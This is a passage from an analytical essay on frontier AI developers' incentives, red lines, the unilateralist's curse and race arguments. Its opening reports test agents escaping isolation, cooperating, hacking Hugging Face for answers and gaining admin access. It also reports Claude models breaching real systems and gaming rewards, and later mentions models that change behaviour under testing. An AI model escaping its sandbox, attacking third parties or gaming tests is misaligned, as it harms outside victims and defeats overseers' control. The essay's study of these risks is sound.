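OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known case. In July the company was measuring the hacking skills of several models, chiefly one that it never intended to release. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began to cooperate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. The cheating didn't improve their scores. According to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level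 access to part of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI clearly didn't want this, and it was one of the victims, but it had taken fewer precautions than it could have. It had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it ran them on many training runs but not on these tests. It later found that the current version of the monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The tests also lacked most of the safeguards that protect customers. Leaving out some safeguards makes sense when testing how dangerous a model is, but that doesn't explain why the monitors were missing.

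There had been warnings. An OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI says the people who handled a related security problem in early July hadn't grasped what the earlier observations meant.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), suggests that haste also played a part. It reported that two employees had emailed executives months earlier with worries about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. If this account is accurate, the executives accepted a small, uncertain increase in danger to keep a launch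 date, as the gain-and-loss rule would predict. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that no new measures followed rests on employees it didn't name.

OpenAI disputes that it was indifferent. A spokesman said the company takes every safety concern seriously, had already slowed some of its AI development and knew it had to improve faster, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis can't settle the matter, because the May observation and the June alert both came before that period.

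Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. In a later assessment, it described four incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Another model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the episode.

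These incidents show how little a developer may know about its own models. One happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Tests before release hadn't revealed such serious problems. In July Anthropic said the models had apparently believed the targets were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that explanation after concluding that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

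The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 test runs Anthropic had searched, or about one in 23,500. That risk would be easy to dismiss for any single test, but a company that runs enough tests should expect some to go wrong.

### The safety work that followed

The companies can fairly reply that they responded to these incidents voluntarily. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its newest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring to the kinds of tests that had gone wrong. Staff who receive a severe alert must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations, and it stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

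Some of the work came before the incidents. Anthropic says it threw away three days of training in February because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. To see what this kind of work might have prevented, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. So developers' own interest in avoiding catastrophe does make AI somewhat safer, and without it the incidents of 2026 might have been worse.

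It achieved less than the companies now think was needed. Anthropic says that by the spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. When the company simulated the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 itself. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger in real use.

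Much of the correction also came only after the damage. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in the autumn over this way of working. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes him as writing that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The method works tolerably well as long as a failure means no more than some stolen data and a few weeks of repairs.

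Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that failures will stay that small. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every frontier developer to act as though it had been responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A company worth more than $1 trillion could in principle pay for damage on that scale, so the prospect of being held fully liable would give it a strong reason to be careful. But no court could make it pay in full for damage a hundred times greater.

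## Developers who disagree about how dangerous AI is

In the previous section's example, a developer that stands to gain $10 billion and can lose at most $1 trillion crosses a red line if it thinks this adds less than 1 percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe. Developers can only estimate that added probability. Suppose two companies face this choice and want equally to avoid the catastrophe. If one company's safety team estimates the added risk at 0.1 percentage points and the other's estimates it at 3, the first company crosses the line and the second doesn't.

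Concern for other people would lower the cutoff for both companies, but they could still disagree about whether the release's risk was above it.

### What the people building AI estimate

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and gave his own estimate of the danger. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several other estimates. Amodei gave his at a conference covered in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the estimate that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave in a November lecture. The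 other two rows come from EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026) and TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | 1 in 3 | AI kills humanity within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", with no date |
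| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | About 20% | Within a year, misaligned AI stops people living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | "Doom", with no definition or date |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction, with no date |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No number | AI probably won't kill everyone, but might |
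| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs, formerly of Meta | No number | Doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. Only Turner and Hubinger estimate the same thing over the same period. Christiano's figure covers a single year but includes outcomes much milder than extinction. He also thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, so his estimate depends on what they do. These details are easily lost, as when Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate and then describes it as a forecast for 2030.

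Shendruk's main complaint is that no data support such numbers. Hinton would largely agree, since he told CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess". The disagreement extends well beyond a few famous people. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as permanently losing control of AI. The rest, about half or more, thought such a disaster less likely.

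*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks LeCun's case for optimism into separate premises. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards at each stage. He thinks the desire to dominate evolved in social animals, and that nobody has much incentive to build it into machines. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Christiano, by contrast, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust ways of aligning it.

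The incidents of 2026 did little to settle this disagreement. Amodei took the Hugging Face break-in as a warning of something far worse within a year. LeCun has "zero concerns" about it, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He says the agents were doing what people had asked, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He has a point about the design, since OpenAI hadn't switched on monitors that would have caught the agents early. A leaky test environment explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they then attacked another company.

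These estimates concern the total danger from AI, but a developer deciding whether to cross a red line needs to know how much crossing it would add to that danger. Someone who thinks doom is 25% likely may also think that their own company's next model won't change that chance, or will even lower it.

### When the most optimistic judge decides

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

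Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate a general problem they call the **unilateralist's curse**. If any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person with the most favorable view of it decides whether it happens.

In their model, a step has a true value for the common good, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* actors estimates that value with some random error and takes the step if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the probability that any one actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

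1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose five developers could each release a model that would do moderate harm, equal to the typical error (one standard deviation) in their estimates. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each developer has about a 16% chance of misjudging the release as good. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is about a 58% chance that at least one releases the model. That chance would be 29% with two developers and 83% with ten.

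No developer in this example is selfish or biased towards optimism. The average of the five estimates is probably close to the truth, but the highest one determines whether the release happens. With five developers, the highest estimate is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, which is just enough to make this harmful release look slightly beneficial.

Several changes to the example affect the result:

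- **A private gain.** Suppose releasing the model also earns its developer something worth half as much to it as the harm. Each developer then has about a 31% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does so rises to 84%.
- **A more harmful step.** If the harm is twice the typical error, the probability falls from 58% to about 11%. The curse is therefore worst where people are very uncertain, as they are about advanced AI.
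- **Shared mistakes.** Frontier developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make some of the same errors. If their errors were identical, the probability would be only 16%, but then all five would release the model together when they were wrong.

A thoughtful developer could partly correct for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a developer's choice matters only if all the others hold back, and that their restraint is evidence that the step is harmful. Suppose good and harmful steps are equally common, and each of five developers independently judges them correctly 84% of the time. A developer that approves of a step should be 84% confident that it is good. If it knew that the other four had considered the same step and rejected it, its confidence should fall below 1%.

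A developer shouldn't always defer to the others, though, because if every developer did, their restraint would no longer be evidence of what they thought. In equilibrium, a developer that approves of a step takes it about 46% of the time with these numbers. The chance that someone takes a harmful step is then about 32%, compared with 58% when developers simply follow their own estimates. If they decided by majority vote instead, the chance would be about 3%.

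This correction requires developers to respect their rivals' judgement about as much as their own. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei is "completely deluded", and someone who believes that has no reason to learn from Anthropic's caution. Some evidence suggests that companies can make similar corrections. The highest bidder in an auction is likely to have overestimated the value of the prize, yet *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* mentions a study of federal auctions in which firms behaved impressively rationally. But a firm that bids too much loses money and can learn from it, whereas a developer might not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

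The developer most worried about AI isn't always the most careful. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has more reason to build first if it expects a disaster to be worse.

### Whether builders believe what suits them

Developers' errors about how dangerous AI is may not be random, as errors are in the unilateralist's curse. People who think AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to spend their careers building it, and some who change their minds leave, as Coxon did. Bostrom and colleagues raise a related concern about votes among those able to take a step. Such a vote may exclude people who lack the ability only because they judged the step to be a bad idea and stopped working towards it.

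This kind of selection could matter a lot. If many people make unbiased estimates of a project's value and only the most optimistic quarter build it, the builders overestimate its value by about 1.27 standard deviations on average. The moderately harmful release in the example would then look good to a typical builder, not only to the most optimistic of five.

Once people have started building AI, they have reasons to remain optimistic, because their income, status and years of work depend on the project being worthwhile. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers have a "strong natural incentive" to make AI agents safe because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). This is close to a pure form of the shared-interest argument, and it suits a company trying to catch up with the leaders. It covers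 only part of the problem, since an agent that breaks into somebody else's computer to serve its user might sell very well. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for AI, says developers should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

But self-interest doesn't explain the table of estimates well. Several of the people with the most to gain from AI also give high estimates of the danger. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out that Altman and Amodei were publicly worrying about runaway AI in the 2010s, long before they ran some of the most valuable companies in the world. Low estimates also come from people who don't build AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026), one of the industry's best-known critics, dismisses that forecast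 as a fantasy.

Some people suspect that developers' interests push up their estimates of the danger. Axios reports that many readers took Hubinger's comment, made a few weeks before Anthropic's share sale, for "fear marketing". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. But LeCun thinks the warnings are terrible marketing. AI stocks fell after several executives called for a slowdown, which suggests he is right about investors.

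In posts reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon says many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press. He is one witness, with about three years' experience at two companies. Marcus rejects the forecast but thinks Coxon is well placed to know what his colleagues believed. If Coxon is right, self-interest affects what developers say in public more than what they think.

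Motivated belief probably has more influence on smaller questions, such as whether a particular test is safe enough to run this week. People can think that AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and still persuade themselves that their own company is the careful one. OpenAI executives reportedly told worried employees that testing had to move as fast as possible. They could say this without changing their minds about extinction, as long as they believed that better monitoring could wait.

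### A test that binds the optimist too

When developers disagree about how dangerous AI is, one that wants to avoid catastrophe may still cross a red line because it thinks the step is safe. The critics' dilemma leaves out this case because it assumes that developers either want to cross the line or don't. Some defenders of red lines could therefore argue that the main purpose of the lines is to replace each developer's private judgement with a shared test, rather than to restrain people with bad intentions.

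A red line could forbid the release of any model that copies itself to another computer without permission during a standard test. LeCun and Christiano could disagree about whether such copying is dangerous and still agree that it had happened. Even a developer that considered the model safe would have to withhold it, like every other developer.

Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that actors "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinions but letting a law, a vote or some other shared procedure decide what they do. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

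A shared test should be a fairly small burden on a developer whose optimism is right. If models have no tendency to copy themselves, as LeCun's view suggests, they will pass and the developer will lose only what it spent on testing. Red lines that forbid an ability, such as the Beijing statement's line on replication, are a greater burden because an optimistic developer would have to give up a model that it considers harmless.

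The break-ins of 2026 support the claim that bad intent isn't the main problem. But disagreement about the danger is only part of the explanation, because developers also profit from taking risks that fall on other people. A developer that could profit might cross the red line even after its model has clearly failed the test, so the test would still need to be enforced with penalties.

### Optimists who stay out

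A voluntary test mainly binds the developers who were already worried. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Altman, whose company has proposed common limits, wants developers to start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own technology. If Meta is too optimistic, it needs the test more than any other developer but is also the least likely to accept it.

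A government can bind such a company by law. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can recreate the curse among countries, because the country that thinks best of a technology is the most likely to allow it. A treaty that every country must ratify can have the opposite problem, because the most sceptical country decides. If five countries must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging it as bad, it fails 58% of the time, by the same calculation as before. Supporters of a red line would do better with an agreement that can take effect even if one country refuses to join and that makes staying out expensive, as the Beijing statement's restrictions on market access would.

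### Disagreement about the test

Developers who disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about what to test. Someone who fears that AI will soon improve itself might want to limit how much AI research AI systems can do. LeCun would presumably start with better test environments. This matters because, in the experiments on climate thresholds, cooperation collapsed when people didn't know where the danger began.

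A shared test still has an advantage over private judgement, because developers can settle it before anyone knows whose model will fail and don't have to argue about it again at every release. If they choose the test by majority vote, one unusually optimistic developer can't decide the outcome. Deciding who gets to vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to take a step may be unfair to the many people the step would affect. For AI, such a vote would also leave out everyone who declined to build it.

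The test could also mistakenly pass a dangerous model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that frontier AI systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Without a shared test, a cautious developer might have withheld the model, but an official pass would give every developer the same false confidence.

### When the cautious are wrong

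The optimist is sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their advice, since dissidents and mavericks who ignored their contemporaries brought about much progress. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the whole idea. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential to authority.

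A badly placed red line can stop all five developers from taking a beneficial step. In the model, if a step is as beneficial as the earlier one was harmful and the developers are free to act on their own judgement, at least one will almost certainly take it, because the chance that all five misjudge it and hold back is only about 1 in 10,000.

Mistakes about how dangerous AI is matter more when people can't correct them. Governments can loosen a red line that turns out to be too strict, although some people may have died waiting for treatments that AI would have helped discover sooner. Nobody can undo human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. So the case for overruling optimistic developers is strong for a few irreversible dangers, and much weaker for risks that developers can observe and correct.

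## The argument that careful developers must stay at the frontier

A developer that fears AI can have a reason to race that an optimist lacks. If other companies will build dangerous AI anyway and take fewer precautions, staying ahead of them may look like the safest course. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Inevitability.** Someone will build powerful AI, whether or not this developer does.
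2. **Influence.** How dangerous that AI is depends on which developers are at the frontier.
3. **Greater care.** This developer is more careful than its rivals.
4. **Conclusion.** Falling behind would make a catastrophe more likely, so this developer should stay at the frontier.

This argument can even become a reason to cross a red line. Suppose a developer's only rival has already crossed one. The developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if the rival leads the race, 10% if the developer leads while keeping to the line, and 13% if it leads after crossing. It has a 50% chance of leading if it crosses and a 10% chance if it doesn't. On these estimates, crossing lowers the overall chance of a catastrophe from 19% to 16.5%.

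- Crossing gives an overall risk of 0.5 × 13% + 0.5 × 20% = 16.5%.
- Holding back gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19%.

The developer believes that crossing the line makes the world safer, so it has a reason to cross even if it cares nothing about money. Under the earlier rule, a developer crosses when *G* > Δ*p* × *L*. This developer believes that Δ*p* is negative, so a larger loss *L* gives it more reason to cross. The shared-interest argument relies on fear of catastrophe to keep developers from crossing, but in this case that fear has the opposite effect.

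The developer would still cross the line if it distrusted its rival only slightly, putting the rival's risk at 14%, one point above its own. The rival may think the same way. If the two are in fact equally careful, both crossing raises the risk to 13%, from 10% if neither did.

A red line that bound both companies would be better even by the developer's own estimates. If keeping to it also cut the rival's risk by three points, to 17%, and the two were equally likely to lead, the overall risk would be 13.5%. So the argument counts against holding back alone, but it gives a developer no reason to oppose a red line enforced on everyone.

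### From a 2015 email to company policy

Sam Altman made a short version of the argument in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk feared DeepMind, Google's AI company, and wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news.

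OpenAI's 2018 Charter adopted this argument as a principle. It said the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. The Charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise follows from the argument, since a company whose only goal is for a careful developer to succeed has no reason to race against another one.

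Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that safety researchers have to study the most capable models, so a company that puts safety first must be able to work with them. Anthropic admitted that this approach might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

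By 2026 the argument was part of Anthropic's official policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace of AI development and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic used this reasoning to justify dropping an earlier promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

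According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI also dropped its promise to step aside for a careful rival when it published new principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to solve safety problems with governments and other AGI projects before going further. This commitment is weaker because no specified condition triggers it and OpenAI stays in the race.

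Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, tried to distinguish Anthropic's strategy from a race to build AI first. He called it a "race to the top", in which companies adopt one another's safety practices because employees, customers and the media reward those practices. He wrote in November that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also acknowledged "a real tension", because the strategy works better for the leading company but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

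Amodei's clarification makes the argument less urgent, because a company can set an example without being first, but companies still have a reason to want the lead. He rejects the idea of a race to be first among companies but keeps it for states. In the same essay, he opposes halting AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### The United States must beat China

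Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the national version of the argument rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some other nation is racing to build it or soon will be. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

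The premise that some developers would take greater care here becomes a claim about politics. The main fear is that an authoritarian government would use AI to make its rule permanent and extend it over other countries. This is a serious worry if governments can control the AI. If they can't, it hardly matters which country built it, so a country that neglects safety in order to win increases a danger that winning won't protect it from.

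It is also unclear whether China is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that neither country has adopted the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. The United States has even allowed Nvidia to ship some advanced chips to China under certain conditions. The paper cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But China might start racing because it believes the United States already has.

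Companies can use the national version of this argument against almost any rule that burdens them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that OpenAI cited competition with China when it opposed restrictions on the use of copyrighted material. Such restrictions have little to do with whether American AI would be safer than Chinese AI.

### Whether someone else will build it anyway

The inevitability premise is plausible for any one developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had no realistic prospect of reaching the frontier, but several companies have since reached it, and the others would continue if one stopped.

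The premise is much less plausible when applied to all frontier developers together. One developer's departure wouldn't end the race, but the race continues only because none of them leaves. And even if powerful AI is inevitable, delaying it could give safety researchers more time.

Developers also affect how inevitable AI is. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, defended it partly on the grounds that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". A critic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that frontier developers could help create political will, rather than just adapt to it, by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. The critic has a point, because politicians have less reason to try to stop AI if the leading experts tell them that nobody can. Karnofsky's prediction also looks less secure now, because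 governments have become considerably more interested in limits since the Hugging Face break-in.

### Several developers who each claim to be the careful one

Altman and Musk started OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Musk also left, and in 2023 he launched xAI. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as both fearing that AI could wipe out humanity, and therefore racing each other to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests.

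If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, yet the argument gives all five a reason to keep racing. Some developers probably are more careful than others, but each is judging itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) contrasts their public commitments to safety with their incentive, as private companies, to beat competitors and gain market share. The incidents of 2026, in which models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, should also make developers less confident.

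OpenAI's old promise to step aside would have been a good test of its sincerity. Keeping it required the company to admit that a rival was careful enough to deserve its help. OpenAI never made that admission in the eight years before it dropped the promise.

### What one more developer does to the race

OpenAI became a competitor to Google without replacing it, and Anthropic did the same with OpenAI. The argument often relies on the contrary assumption that the frontier is a place somebody will occupy, so a careful company can keep a careless one out by occupying it.

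OpenAI was bidding against DeepMind for staff from its first day. Hours before OpenAI's public launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk urged the team to recruit the best people in the world and work with "a high sense of urgency". Nobody can say how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI, but its founders feared DeepMind and were plainly trying to outpace it.

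Anthropic's early restraint also gave way to competition. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalls confronting employees over what seemed to be a broken promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Many of them disputed that this had happened. Anthropic held back its first model in 2022 but now has a commercial lead, though Amodei says it has sometimes given up parts of that lead for the sake of its mission.

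*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how additional labs affect the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake, while labs that advance sooner have a better chance of winning a commercial prize. As more labs join, each may put a smaller share of its effort into capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calibrates because a catastrophe could start at more labs. So a careful newcomer makes the world safer only if its influence on the other labs reduces risk by more than its own entry adds.

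### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by using the time to make superintelligence safe. Katzke and Futerman's warnings about a rival's attack and a threat to democracy at home apply to this plan too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the government might not want to use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

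Anthropic has promised to delay if it is about to build AI that could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams in fields that affect international security, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

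This promise would help if one company were far ahead. In a close race it might never apply, because clear evidence about rivals' internal models is hard to get. If Anthropic knew that it was three months ahead, the promise would still cover a delay of less than three months, even if the safety work needed longer.

OpenAI's record is a reason to doubt such promises. The company set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence and pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it never kept the pledge.

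### Safety research that needs the newest models

Defenders of the argument can reply that only frontier developers can do the most useful safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* gives several reasons. The worst problems may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how these methods change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

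OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly reports that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. *The Checklist*, by an Anthropic safety researcher, treats keeping up with capabilities as part of preparing for more powerful AI. Another reason, mentioned by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that highly capable models could do some of the alignment research themselves.

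These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for their employer to be ahead of its competitors. Researchers could learn a great deal from the second-best model, or from a competitor's model if they were allowed to examine it. METR and Redwood Research analysed the Hugging Face break-in without building a frontier model. But unlike a company studying its own models, they needed OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI asked them to examine only a limited period.

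The need to study frontier models has also become a reason to slow down. In September, Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying them to prevent such behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers already have plenty to study and mainly lack time.

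### What rivals have copied

The best defence of staying at the frontier is that other companies follow a careful leader. Amodei says this happens partly through competition for talent. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no examples, so outsiders can't check how often it works.

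A reputation for responsibility also attracts people who help a company move faster and compete, as it did for OpenAI. In 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's recruits were dismissing DeepMind's offers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

The evidence on safety frameworks is better. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, and that some companies introduced filters much like its own to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such documents.

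Anthropic's example probably contributed to this, but governments were also asking for such policies. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set risk thresholds, and others joined later.

The measures that spread were also fairly inexpensive. Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost, but that the most demanding measures in its old policy might be impossible without collective action. Its promise to learn from competitors is similarly limited. If a competitor develops a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

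Even if companies widely copy each other's safety work, that might not be enough if they keep racing. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the risk of catastrophe under racing is 75%. A rule that makes every lab devote a quarter of its effort to safety lowers the risk to 53.6%, while coordination among the labs lowers it to 4.1%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a race to the top could spread safety work and still leave most of the danger, because each lab would gain as much as before by going faster.

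Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They accept that a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise that nobody will keep. But they argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should campaign harder for regulation. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would limit the pace of all frontier developers, including Anthropic.

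## Industries whose interest in survival did not protect them

Companies in other industries have also had strong reasons to avoid causing a disaster. Banks before 2008 wanted to stay solvent, Newfoundland's fishing companies wanted the cod to last, and chemical companies and nuclear operators needed the public to tolerate their plants. The shared-interest argument implies that all four industries should have shown restraint. Only American nuclear power showed much, and its operators had a lot of outside help.

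### Banks before the 2008 crisis

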